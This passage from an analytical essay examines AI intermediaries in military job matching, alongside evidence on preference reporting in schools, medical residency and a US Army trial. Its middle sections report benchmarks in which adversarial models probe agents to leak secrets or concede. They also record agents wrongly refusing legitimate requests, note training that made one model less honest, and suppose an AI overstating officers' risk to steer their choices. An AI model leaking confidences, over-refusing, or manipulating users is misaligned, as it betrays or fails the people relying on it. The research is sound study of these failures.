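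The case is much harder for an AI that serves both sides. Under the Restatement's conditions, it must tell headquarters any fact that would affect headquarters' judgement, and the risk of losing a nine-point officer plainly qualifies. But it also owes A confidentiality. The only clean solution is for headquarters to agree beforehand that it does not want to know what officers say in confidence, and for the AI to tell officers about this agreement before they say anything.

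The AI probably could not keep the secret while using it to rule A out for Z. Headquarters would notice that its best candidate for Z had gone elsewhere and ask why, and C would want to know what had happened to X. The AI would then have to reveal the illness, mislead them or refuse to explain. A shared intermediary should therefore use what an officer tells it in confidence for matching only if the officer has agreed and a published rule makes the information relevant. Otherwise, it should match A as if A had said nothing.

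### How well language models keep secrets

Even a loyal assistant may give things away. Li and Shi (2026) tested this in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 multi-turn scenarios published that June. In each, a principal gives an AI agent a task, along with private facts, limits and positions to maintain. Another language model then plays a counterparty that probes, flatters or invents deadlines to extract information or concessions from the agent. The benchmark covers six kinds of failure. The examples below are invented to fit an officer's assistant.

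| Failure type | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a fact it should withhold | Tells a unit that the officer's spouse is ill |
| Capitulation | Gives up the principal's position under pressure | Accepts a remote post because the unit demands an answer today |
| Posture | Hints at weakness without stating a fact | Remarks that the officer is anxious to get this settled |
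| Authoring | Puts the secret into a document it drafts | Mentions a possible resignation in a letter to a unit |
| Moderation | Breaks a third party's confidence | Names the colleague who told the officer about a vacancy |
| Sanity | Refuses the principal's own legitimate request | Won't summarise the officer's own notes about the illness |

The last type prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything. A program searches each conversation for the withheld facts under various names, and two language models judge whether the agent failed its principal.

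Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the scenarios, each under three sets of instructions, and repeated the evaluation five times. The models fell into two groups, with one in between. Nine failed in fewer than 20 per cent of cases, among them versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. GLM-4.6 failed in 46 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 54 per cent, GPT-5 in 71 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 per cent. The last three refused legitimate requests in 67 per cent of conversations and leaked information in 3 per cent, whereas the nine better models refused in 14 per cent and leaked in 12 per cent. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the ranking matters less than the difference between the two kinds of failure. An officer might never find out that an assistant leaks information, but would soon notice if it refused to help.

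One set of instructions contained seven rules for loyal behaviour, which Li and Shi derived from more than 50 failed conversations. One rule is to decline without naming what is being withheld. If a commander asks about A and the assistant replies that it can't discuss the health of A's family, it has given away most of the secret. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent in one run, but made the three models that already refused too much refuse even more. With the rules, the agent also sometimes began to treat its own principal as the adversary. In a separate test of 12 requests from the principal, it wrongly refused nine. Labelling each message to show who would read the reply cut the wrongful refusals to three.

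An intermediary that serves two sides could hardly use such a label, because whoever it is talking to is always both a principal and someone it must keep the other principal's secrets from.

### Is there a trade-off between leaking and refusing?

Li and Shi also trained small open models to imitate a larger model that had the loyalty rules in its instructions. Further rounds of training, more data and several kinds of reinforcement learning mostly reduced either leaks or refusals while increasing the other, and no version had few of both. They conclude that the trade-off is structural, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 as outside support. Anthropic had found that training the previous version to withstand adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Dropping that training made the new version more honest, but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

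"Structural" is probably too strong. In Li and Shi's own results, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in only 5.5 per cent of cases overall, so it can't have leaked or refused very often, although its results varied a lot between runs. The failed attempts to escape the trade-off all used models with about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Later training results also give reason for doubt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, published in September, built a much larger collection of 10,298 scenarios about bargaining, complaints, applications and advice. They trained models against a "blind opponent", a language model that sees only the conversation and tries to work out the principal's secrets from it. A separate model acts as judge and scores how much the opponent recovered:

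L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the seriousness of secret i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how much of it the opponent learned, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The reward for a reply is U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the task from 0 to 1. If A's secrets are the illness (weight 3) and a preferred moving date (weight 1), a reply that fully reveals the illness but not the date has an L of 0.75, which lowers its reward by 0.375. The model produces several replies to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

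Scoring what an opponent can infer catches leaks that a search for forbidden words would miss. If an assistant asks for a post within 20 minutes of a cancer hospital, any commander could guess that someone is ill, even though the assistant never mentioned an illness. When Huang and colleagues left out the opponent's guesses and compared replies directly with the list of secrets, the trained model's leakage was 22.6 points higher.

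| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Task progress before | Task progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |

Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11 per cent and GPT-5.5 leaked 19 per cent without this training. Huang and colleagues found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 per cent of a sample of replies, with similar rates before and after training, so the trained models were not keeping secrets by lying more. Most of the remaining leaks came from saying too much, as when an agent made a legitimate request and added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

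The same training taught models to resist manipulation. Marin-8B was given an adviser's task with a mix of sound and planted evidence, and 80 per cent of the time it chose the option that the sound evidence supported, up from 52 per cent. An officer's assistant needs this skill when a unit oversells a post.

Huang and colleagues then tested their smallest model on PrincipalBench. Training cut its refusals of legitimate requests from 42 to 11 per cent, while its leaks fell slightly, from 12 to 10 per cent. A model can therefore improve on one failure without getting worse on the other. Some trade-off may remain among the best models, since one of Li and Shi's trained Llama models leaked less (about 6 per cent) but refused slightly more (14 per cent).

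Neither study tests an agent that owes duties to both sides. Each episode has one principal, and the other party is an opponent to whom the agent owes at most honesty and courtesy. PrincipalBench comes closest in its moderation scenarios, where the principal may be a mediator or a personnel officer with other people's secrets to protect. Huang and colleagues also left out cases in which the law or an institution requires disclosure, although an army may well require officers to report some things. An assignment intermediary trained with their reward would learn to treat headquarters as an adversary. A two-sided reward would have to credit progress for both parties and penalise leaks in both directions, and somebody would have to decide how to weight these terms.

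### What developers tell their models to do

An army that deploys an AI agent will probably build it on a commercial model, whose developer has already published rules for conflicts between the organisation deploying it and the person using it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users. The Army would be the operator and officer A the user.

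An operator can restrict what Claude does, but the constitution gives users some protections that the operator cannot remove. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It must not mislead users when they would object to this or when it could seriously hurt them, and it must not manipulate them against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency.

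If the Army told Claude not to discuss anyone's chances of getting a post, Claude could comply, but it should tell A that it can't discuss this subject. Claude should refuse an instruction to promise A confidentiality and then report the conversation, or to claim falsely that Z will be gone by tonight. The case is harder if the Army openly announces that its assistant passes on any sign that an officer may resign. Nobody is deceived, so these protections against betrayal would not obviously stop Claude from reporting A, and they do not give A an assistant that is on A's side.

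OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on October 29, 2026 around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent as one of them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. In this case, the Army is the developer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds this chain of command essentially unchanged, except that the top level, which neither developers nor users can override, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information.

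The new version also has a section on how a model should handle information from earlier. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the change, information that suits a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document. In the Spec's example, a user once told the model she was pregnant, and a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal it. The model should also answer fully and accurately if a user asks how it used that information.

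If the Army's instructions don't mention confidences, the pregnancy example settles A's case, and the assistant should keep the illness out of anything it writes to headquarters or a unit. The Spec also says that inferred preferences never override explicit instructions from the same level or above, so if A's preference list puts Z first, the assistant shouldn't move X to the top even if it infers that A needs the hospital.

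But the Army might instruct the assistant to flag likely resignations, while A asks it to keep the conversation private. The Army's instruction would outrank A's request unless the top-level protection of private information applied, and it's unclear whether telling an employer's own personnel office counts as improper exposure. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases, and the pregnancy example fits that description. If A asked what the assistant had passed on, A would at least have the right to a truthful answer, though by then it might be too late.

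OpenAI defends the chain of command by arguing that if models chose which instructions to obey according to what was good for society, OpenAI would in effect be deciding moral questions for everybody. Riedl and Desai object that ranking the deploying company's instructions above the user's lets the company secretly instruct an agent to act against the person who relies on it. They were discussing an earlier version of the Spec, but the current version keeps the same order.

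Both sides have a point, and separate roles would satisfy both. A model can follow its deployer faithfully and still be loyal to A if A, or an organisation that exists to represent officers, deploys it. Written rules alone would not guarantee this. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Unequal assistants

Some personal assistants will be better than others, and Stocker and Lehr warn of an arms race that favours people with more money, data and skill. The differences are already large. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an opponent could recover 58 per cent of the protected information from an untrained Qwen3-4B but only 11 per cent from Claude Opus 4.8. If a colonel pays for the best model and a lieutenant uses a free one, the lieutenant's assistant might reveal information that the colonel's would protect.

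A strategy-proof rule removes much of this advantage, because no assistant can improve on an honest list. But a better assistant can still write a more persuasive claim for compassionate priority, prepare its officer for interviews, or notice that leaving a course off a record would help. The institution could reduce these differences by giving everyone the same assistant and letting an independent body run it. There is a precedent for a loyal adviser paid by the institution, since armies already pay for defence lawyers who represent soldiers against the army's own prosecutors. Officers would need good evidence that the assistant was independent, because one the Army pays for could easily have a shadow principal.

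### The cost of competing assistants

Loyal assistants might also waste a lot of effort. Stocker and Lehr point out that when agents bargain one to one, the parties may spend heavily on improving their bargaining position, which creates nothing of value. A thousand officers' assistants could each send headquarters a well-written appeal every week, and headquarters would need its own AI to read them. Assistants for officers and units could also arrange private deals before the matching begins.

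A fixed rule limits this waste because it leaves little to negotiate. An assistant can submit a list and claim any published priority for which its officer qualifies, but arguing will not change how the program treats either. The Army could also limit appeals to claims that someone misapplied a rule. This reply is weaker wherever officials keep discretion, because if a personnel officer can override the match for good reasons, every loyal assistant will look for them.

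### Bargains that nobody proposes

Separate assistants may also miss agreements that would benefit both sides. Suppose A would be just as happy at Z as at X if the Army paid for the spouse's treatment near Z, an expense headquarters values at three points. Headquarters could then send A to Z, B to Y and C to X, for a total of 21 after that expense. This is better for headquarters than the 18 it would get by sending A to X, and C gets a second choice instead of a last, while B is at Y either way. But A says nothing for fear of being marked as likely to leave, and headquarters doesn't advertise the offer because it expects every officer to ask for it. An AI that both sides trusted could identify the deal and suggest it.

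No matching rule will produce this bargain if people can rank only posts, but the form can also let them rank different terms for the same post. West Point let cadets rank a branch with ordinary service separately from the same branch with extra service, and an army could do the same with "Z" and "Z with specialist medical support". Deals that an institution can foresee therefore don't need a shared adviser, because A's assistant can explain the option and A can rank it.

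For other deals, the two sides could use a program as a go-between. Each assistant would send it the terms its side would accept, and the program would reveal only whether the terms overlapped. Cryptographers can build such a program with secure multi-party computation, a technique that keeps each side's terms hidden from the other. Its guarantees apply to fixed computations and not to open-ended conversation, as Huang and colleagues note, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the program will compare. The program also cannot make people honest, since A could ask for more support than the spouse needs.

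The remaining deals are those that nobody has thought of, and a shared AI would have a real advantage in finding them. It might learn from a long conversation with A that treatment was the obstacle, and from headquarters' budget that money was available. However, it would learn about the treatment only if A confided in it, and A has little reason to confide in an AI that also reports to headquarters. A's own assistant could hear the whole story and ask, with A's permission, whether the Army ever pays for specialist treatment near Z. The question would reveal part of A's secret, but A would have agreed to that to get an answer.

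## Whether people report their preferences honestly: schools and hospitals

A still has to decide what to put on the preference list, whoever A's assistant works for. Every view described so far uses these lists in some way, if only to predict who will resign, and so depends on how honestly people fill them in. Most of the evidence on this comes from school systems and medical training programmes, which have collected such lists for decades.

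### How Boston's parents played the system

Under immediate acceptance, failing to get into a first-choice school can hurt a student's chances at other schools. The Boston school district's official guide told parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools" (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, 2006). A parents' group in the west of the city recommended either putting an undersubscribed school first or putting a popular school first and a safe one second.

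District officials still doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked them to name the city's most popular elementary school, and they named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every family nearby ranked it first. The officials said of course not, because families without priority couldn't get in.

The records for 2001–02 show the same thinking. Only 45 families listed the Lyndon second, while 151 listed it first. For the Quincy, another popular school, the numbers were 35 and 187. Both schools filled up with first-choice applicants, so listing either second was useless, and most parents seem to have known it. They were less careful about schools that took pupils from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 places and 618 first-choice applicants, but 536 other families wasted their second choice on it. Nearly a fifth of students listed two oversubscribed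 schools as their top two, and 27 per cent of those students got no school on their list.

In the district's main entry grades, at least 77 per cent of pupils got the school their parents had listed first. But many parents had listed a school first because their child could get in, so the figure is weak evidence of how many were satisfied.

### Who gains from a rule that rewards gaming

In the three-officer example, A lost the post at Y under immediate acceptance by submitting an honest list. Pathak and Sönmez (2013), in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, cite their earlier proof that strategic families benefit from the Boston rule when other families are honest. In effect, an honest family ranks behind all the strategic families at every school except its first choice. Strategic families do at least as well as they would under deferred acceptance, provided they know everyone's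 preferences and settle on the outcome that suits them best. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the reform at a public hearing in 2005 and asked instead for more help in making informed choices.

The theorem is consistent with many honest students doing better under the Boston rule. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) shows that this happens in large markets where many pupils share the same priority and schools must break ties. Many strategic students there do worse. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020) accounts for families' errors in judging their chances of admission, and estimates that families would gain from a switch to deferred acceptance with honest lists. Assuming that families judged their chances correctly would have led to the opposite conclusion. A good part of the case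 against rules like the Boston one is therefore that people make mistakes when they try to game them.

Families would gain little from an AI adviser that taught all of them to game assignment rules that reward strategic lists. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues cite a proof that if all families know each other's preferences and respond as well as they can, none ends up better off than under deferred acceptance with honest lists. The advice would take a great deal of effort and at best leave families as well off as deferred acceptance would have.

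### Chicago and England

Chicago dropped its version of the Boston rule in the middle of an admissions round. In autumn 2009, about 14,000 applicants competed for 3,040 places at nine selective high schools, and each could rank up to four. Before announcing the results, officials found that the rule had rejected pupils with high test scores because of the order in which those pupils had listed schools. The district asked all applicants to submit a new list and placed them by serial dictatorship, in order of test score.

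Two years earlier, England's 2007 School Admissions Code had banned "first preference first" arrangements at more than 150 local authorities. Under these arrangements, a school gave priority to children whose parents had ranked it higher. The education secretary complained that this forced parents to play an "admissions game" with their children's future. Many authorities moved to deferred acceptance.

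Pathak and Sönmez point out that people could still game the replacements, because Chicago and many English authorities limited the number of schools on a list. As *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) notes, deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only if applicants can freely rank every school. A pupil who fills all four lines with schools out of reach may end up with no place. Chicago therefore told families to rank schools honestly and also to identify some where they had a reasonable chance. New York, which allowed 12 choices, told families to rank them by true preference. This was sound advice for ordering the 12 schools but didn't help families choose which ones to list. Between 20 and 30 per cent of students used every line.

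The reforms still helped, by a measure that Pathak and Sönmez define. They call one rule more manipulable than another if someone can gain by lying under the first whenever someone can under the second, and in at least one other situation. By this test, Chicago's old rule was more manipulable than its new one, and letting students list more schools makes deferred acceptance less manipulable. Chicago raised its limit to six schools the following year. An AI intermediary should check for such a limit before it tells anyone that they can safely report their true preferences.

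### Doctors and psychologists who misreport anyway

The American residency match has used an applicant-proposing form of deferred acceptance since Roth and Peranson's redesign, and its organisers tell students to list programmes in their true order of preference. Yet *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports a survey of 579 students in which 17 per cent said that their list differed from their true preferences, though only 5 per cent gave strategy as the reason.

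Researchers can't observe people's true preferences directly, so Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, used payments to set them. They recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools shortly after the students had submitted their real residency rankings in 2017. Each student entered a simulated match in which 50 applicants competed for ten places at each of five invented programmes. A place at the best programme paid a $50 gift card, places at the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, and anyone left unmatched got $5. The researchers gave each student a random test score that affected how the programmes ranked them, and told the students that the simulation would use the residency match's standard algorithm.

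The best list ranked the programmes in order of payment, but 23.3 per cent of the students submitted something else, most often the same five programmes in a different order. This mistake was more common among students who said they had misreported in the real match (33 per cent, against 22.6 per cent of the rest), which suggests that behaviour in the experiment partly reflected behaviour in the real match.

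Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2016), in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found a way to detect applicants who misreport their preferences in a real match. Since 2014, Israeli psychology departments have filled their graduate places by a form of deferred acceptance. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. The scholarships are prestigious, carry no obligations, and range from about $2,000 a year to more than $55,000 over five years. Departments also don't see applicants' rankings, so it is hard to think of a good reason to prefer the unfunded version.

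Of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place at a programme with scholarships, 137 (19.5 per cent) either ranked it above the funded version or left the funded version out. These applicants had psychology degrees and two weeks to complete their lists, and every official email reminded them that only honesty made sense. The true rate of misreporting was probably higher, because this test cannot detect applicants who put the wrong programme first. Surveys are also unreliable for detecting misreporting, since only 29 of the 53 people in a later survey who had made the scholarship mistake admitted it.

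### Parents in the laboratory

Most laboratory experiments on school choice have used students. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) compared 324 parents with 216 students. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven schools, and participants earned £55 for a place at their top choice. They knew how many places each school had, how many competitors liked it best, and their own priority there.

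Freer and colleagues found that only 26 per cent of parents and 22 per cent of students submitted an honest list under deferred acceptance, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier experiments had found anything from 16 to over 90 per cent. Because the exact rate depends heavily on the design, the comparison between rules is more informative. Freer and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses the matching with the lowest sum of ranks, which amounts to a weighted sum that counts everyone's satisfaction equally and gives the institution's goal no weight. People can gain by lying under this rule, but 23 per cent of parents were honest, about the same share as under deferred acceptance.

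These parents were therefore no more honest when honesty was safe. Previous experiments have consistently found more misreporting under the Boston rule than under deferred acceptance, so people respond when the reward for gaming is easy to see. They seem much less able to distinguish a rule that offers no reward for gaming from one where the reward is hard to find.

### Why people do it

Distrust explains little of this. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's sample, 97 per cent of students trusted the organisers to run the algorithm honestly. Students who doubted that programmes would rank applicants fairly were five percentage points more likely to submit the best list. In Israel, only three people in the survey blamed the scholarship mistake on misunderstanding or mistrusting the system. But an army that introduces a new AI agent to run its assignments may be trusted less than a decades-old medical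 institution.

Pessimism is a likelier cause of these mistakes than overconfidence. Medical students who overrated their own performance were eight percentage points more likely to submit the best list, after adjusting for other differences. In the simulated match, the error rate was 28.6 per cent in the second-lowest tenth of assigned test scores and 14 per cent in the second-highest. Israeli applicants whom no department would accept were more than twice as likely as others to make the scholarship mistake.

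In an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, groups of four people ranked cash prizes, and a program handed the prizes out by serial dictatorship in order of a random priority score. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people with the lowest score misreported their preferences about 37 percentage points more often than people with the highest. Because the scores were random, differences in people's ability to work out the rules cannot explain the gap.

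People with a poor chance of getting their first choice may misreport their preferences because they think ranking it first will hurt their chances elsewhere, as it can under the Boston rule. Or they may understand the rule but dislike being turned down. The economists Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin argued in 2022 that loss aversion could account for such choices. A person who ranks a scholarship first starts to hope for it, and the disappointment of not getting it may outweigh the small chance of winning. Such a person is not making a mistake by ranking it lower, and deferred acceptance isn't strategy-proof for them.

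Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested a version of this idea by reminding half the students where they expected to match just before they submitted their lists. The reminder made no difference, although it was only a mild emotional prompt. Israeli applicants gave reasons that fit both accounts. Some said their chances of a scholarship were slim, which could mean they wanted to avoid disappointment. Others said they were improving their chances of admission, which is a misunderstanding. Misunderstanding is probably the larger factor, since students who had taken advice from the residency match's own website were 12 points more likely to submit the best list. But careful students may be more likely to read the website, so the advice itself may explain only part of that difference.

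### What the mistakes cost

Many false lists do not change the assignment, because the people most likely to leave out an ambitious choice would not have got it anyway. Hassidim and colleagues re-ran the Israeli match with the scholarship mistakes corrected and found that between three and ten of 130 applicants had lost a scholarship. Freer and colleagues found that most false lists under deferred acceptance had no effect on the assignment, and none helped the people who submitted them. Under the rule that minimises ranks, 6 per cent did, but more false lists changed the assignment and more people harmed themselves.

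That is a better argument for deferred acceptance than the claim that it makes people honest. But deferred acceptance gave participants schools about half a place lower on their true lists, on average, than the rule that minimises ranks (2.84 against 2.35), though the rank-minimising rule left half of them with justified envy.

These mistakes are expensive for some people. Medical students who submitted false preference lists earned $18.20 on average, while the others earned $22.80. Lower test scores among those who misreported explain part of the gap, but it was widest among students with high scores, who had the most to lose. Women were eight percentage points more likely than men to misreport. Rees-Jones and Skowronek therefore conclude that such mistakes benefit men overall in the residency match, even though the algorithm applies the same rules to everyone.

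Mistakes that don't change anyone's assignment can still mislead the institution. Suppose 100 officers want a post at X, but 60 leave it off their lists because they think they have no chance. The same person may get X either way, but headquarters will see only 40 requests and may conclude that X needs a bonus to attract people. An AI intermediary that infers officers' preferences from their past lists would also underestimate demand for X. It would then learn to recommend modest posts to officers who resemble the 60 who left X off.

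### Rules that people can see through

Li proposed a stricter test than strategy-proofness. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a person might depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. People can then see that honesty is safe even if they can't reason through every case.

Suppose the three officers choose in person in the order A, C, B, and A takes X. C can now choose Y or Z, and takes Y because C prefers it. Choosing Z would certainly leave C worse off.

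Now suppose headquarters collects lists beforehand and makes the same choices on the officers' behalf. C's true order is Y, X, Z, but C thinks Y will be popular and considers listing X first. The honest list might bring only X, if A takes Y. The false list might bring Y, if A takes X. The best result of lying beats the worst result of honesty, so honesty is no longer obviously safe. To see that it is safe, C has to compare the two lists case by case:

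| If A takes | C's honest list gives | C's false list gives |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Y |
| Y | X | X |
| Z | Y | X |

In Li's experiment, 29 per cent of the submitted lists were false. Each false list cost its owner 21 cents on average, compared with earnings of about 64 cents a round. People made mistakes far less often when they chose in turn instead of submitting lists.

Applicants have more trouble seeing that honesty is safe under deferred acceptance, because its acceptances are provisional. A may fear that asking for X first will mean losing Y to C. In fact Y will drop C when A applies, but A has to follow a chain of rejections to find this out. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) proves that, in general, no procedure that always produces a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof for either side, even if it asks people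 for one decision at a time. There are exceptions when the posts rank people similarly enough. If every post uses the same order of merit, for instance, people can choose in turn.

An institution with a single order of merit could therefore let officers choose in turn, much as West Point once did in an auditorium, with an AI agent telling each officer which posts are left. The constrained priority mechanism could work the same way, with each person choosing from the posts that the minimum standard leaves open. Where priorities differ from post to post, the institution has to give up stability or rely on explanation.

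### Whether a better explanation helps

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, suggest describing a rule to each person as a menu. The program uses everyone else's lists to work out which posts are open to that person, then gives them the one they rank highest. For deferred acceptance, it can find A's menu by matching B and C without A, with the posts making the offers. B gets X, C gets Y, and Z stays empty. A's menu contains every post that is empty or ranks A above the person it holds, here Y and Z. A prefers Y and gets it, as under the usual procedure. Nothing A writes can change the menu, so A can only lose by misstating which item is better.

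The usual description of deferred acceptance explains each round of applications but leaves people to work out that honesty is safe. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which many people could learn to calculate the mechanism's outcome without realising this. The parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, since 88 per cent of participants passed a quiz on the rules but most still submitted false lists.

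Telling people to be honest without explaining why does not seem to be enough either. *Gendered Navigation of Advice and Suboptimal Behavior in Matching Algorithms* (Skowronek and He, 2026) combined data from a simulated residency match with interviews of 66 medical students. Men were more likely than women to look for information beyond the official advice, and understood the algorithm better as a result. Many students described the official advice as little more than "follow your heart", according to the publisher's summary, *Fair Matching Systems Can Still Produce Unequal Outcomes, New Research Finds* (INFORMS, 2026).

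An AI intermediary could do better at little cost by showing every officer a worked example with that officer's own list and answering follow-up questions. Understanding the rule would then depend less on who seeks help. Nobody has yet shown that this would make officers report their preferences more honestly, and an officer who dreads rejection might leave out an ambitious choice even after a perfect explanation.

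### Warnings from the platform

Even under a strategy-proof rule, people also need to know their chances, because they have to decide how many schools to visit and when to stop looking. A family that is too optimistic may stop too soon. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of one remedy in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut. While families were still applying, the school choice platform estimated their chances and warned those at high risk of getting no place. The researchers measured the effect through a randomized trial and by comparing families just above and just below the risk level that triggered a warning.

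In response, 22 per cent of the families at risk added schools to their lists, which cut their risk of getting no place by 58 per cent. Their children also enrolled at schools that raise test scores more, by 0.10 standard deviations. Most families did not add a school, perhaps because they had a private school in mind or had already listed every school they would accept.

This is the closest example in the school choice evidence to an intermediary that advises the people it assigns. The advice only encouraged families to lengthen their lists, not to reorder them. Under deferred acceptance, adding acceptable schools below the ones a family prefers cannot hurt that family. Telling a pessimistic officer that X is a long shot might prompt the mistake that the medical students made, so an intermediary that gives this warning should add that X can stay at the top.

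The school system and the families also wanted the same thing, because a child without a place is a problem for both. But an army has posts that it struggles to fill, and it would gain if nervous officers added those posts to their lists. An AI agent working for headquarters could get them to do so by slightly overstating their risk of missing out, and no single officer could tell. If the Army published how many of the officers it warned in earlier years missed out, officers as a group could check whether the warnings were accurate.

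## Whether honouring preferences helps the institution: the US Army trial

School and hospital matches show how people fill in preference lists, but they rarely show whether using those lists helps the institution. Davis, Greenberg and Jones (*An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, 2023) ran a randomized trial with 9,577 US Army officers in 115 separate markets and followed their later careers. In some markets the Army matched officers to jobs by deferred acceptance, and in the rest its career managers matched them by hand.

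Both methods used the preference lists, so the trial compares two ways of honouring preferences. It cannot show what would happen if the Army ignored them.

### How the marketplace works

Since 2017 the Army has run an online marketplace for most officers who are due to move, and over 14,000 now use it each year. The Human Resources Command divides them into markets by rank and occupation, so infantry captains are in one market and logistics majors in another. The average market in the trial had 80 to 85 officers and 110 to 120 jobs.

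Pay hardly varies within a market, so officers choose jobs for other reasons. They like to be near where they or their spouses were born, on the coast or, most of all, in Europe. Their tastes also differ widely. The average correlation between two officers' rankings was below 0.1, far lower than among Acharya and colleagues' refugee families. Private deals may have made the officers' tastes look more varied than they were. The year before, when units took little part, the correlation was 0.17.

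Each market stays open for six to eight weeks. Officers rank jobs and units rank officers, and both can change their lists until the market closes. They can also talk and hold interviews. Neither side can see the other's list, but officers can see whether a unit has ranked them, and a unit sees a signal beside any officer who has placed one of its jobs in the top 10 per cent of all the jobs in the market. In a market with 200 jobs, an officer can signal interest in 20 at a time. The signal doesn't commit the officer, who can move a job up the list to get an interview and move it down again the next day.

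### What the trial compared

The Army and the researchers randomly assigned markets to the two methods before the marketplace opened in October 2019. Under either method, managers first placed officers with special circumstances, such as a relative's medical needs or a spouse who was also in the Army. These officers typically make up about a tenth of a market.

In the markets without the algorithm, managers then usually paired officers and units that had ranked each other first, as the Army had told them to try to do. They matched everyone else as they saw fit. In the other markets, managers used deferred acceptance, with officers applying to units, to place everyone still without a job. They then checked the results and changed the placements of 5 to 10 per cent of officers, for instance to make sure only qualified officers would train others.

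Headquarters kept other ways to protect its interests. It cut the number of jobs to the number of officers before the matching began, and so decided which jobs would stay empty. It also completed the rankings that officers and units had left unfinished, partly at random and partly by its own priorities.

Some managers did not use the method assigned to them. Markets assigned to deferred acceptance were 76 percentage points more likely to use it than other markets. The results below compare markets by assigned method, so they probably understate the effect of using deferred acceptance.

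### What changed

| Outcome | Markets matched by managers | Difference with deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Match changes by managers, per officer | 1.38 | 0.49 fewer |
| Days from market closing to final match | 25 | 3.4 fewer |
| Officers with justified envy | 9.6% | 3.2 points lower |
| Average rank of the job received, if the officer had ranked it | 7.9 | 1.3 places better |
| Still in the Army in September 2021 | 93.4% | 1.1 points higher |
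| Still in the Army in September 2022 | 84.9% | 0.3 points higher (not significant) |
| First-year evaluations with the top rating | 48.3% | 0.6 points lower (not significant) |
| Promoted by September 2022 | 29.6% | 0.5 points higher (not significant) |

The clearest benefit was to the managers. The time they saved is better evidence of this than the 35 per cent fall in the number of matches they changed, which is partly a result of the counting method. The researchers counted any match as a manager's change unless the algorithm had produced it or the officer and unit had ranked each other first, so using the algorithm was almost certain to lower the count.

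Justified envy fell by a third. Deferred acceptance would have eliminated it if managers had always used it and never altered the result. But a manager who moves one officer into a popular job by hand can create justified envy among many others.

The evidence on retention is weaker. About 6.6 per cent of officers in the manager-matched markets had left by September 2021, roughly a year after starting their new jobs. Deferred acceptance cut this by 1.1 percentage points, or a sixth. The p-value is 0.025, but it rises to 0.15 after correcting for testing retention at three dates. A year later the gap had shrunk to 0.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.9 points in retention to a gain of 1.5. The algorithm may have led a few officers to put off leaving, or the first-year result may have been partly luck.

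Officers also did not perform measurably better. The confidence interval for first-year evaluations rules out a gain of more than 1 percentage point in the share of top ratings, and a loss of more than 2.2. The ratings are a crude measure because they are subjective and a senior officer can give the top one to no more than 49 per cent of the people they rate, but promotions showed no measurable improvement either.

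Officers assigned by the algorithm got jobs somewhat higher on their lists than other officers did, though this result loses its statistical significance under stricter tests. When the Army asked officers how satisfied they were with their assignments, the two groups gave almost the same answers. NBER's *An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism*, a summary of the project's outcomes, therefore overstates the results when it reports that the algorithm significantly improved satisfaction.

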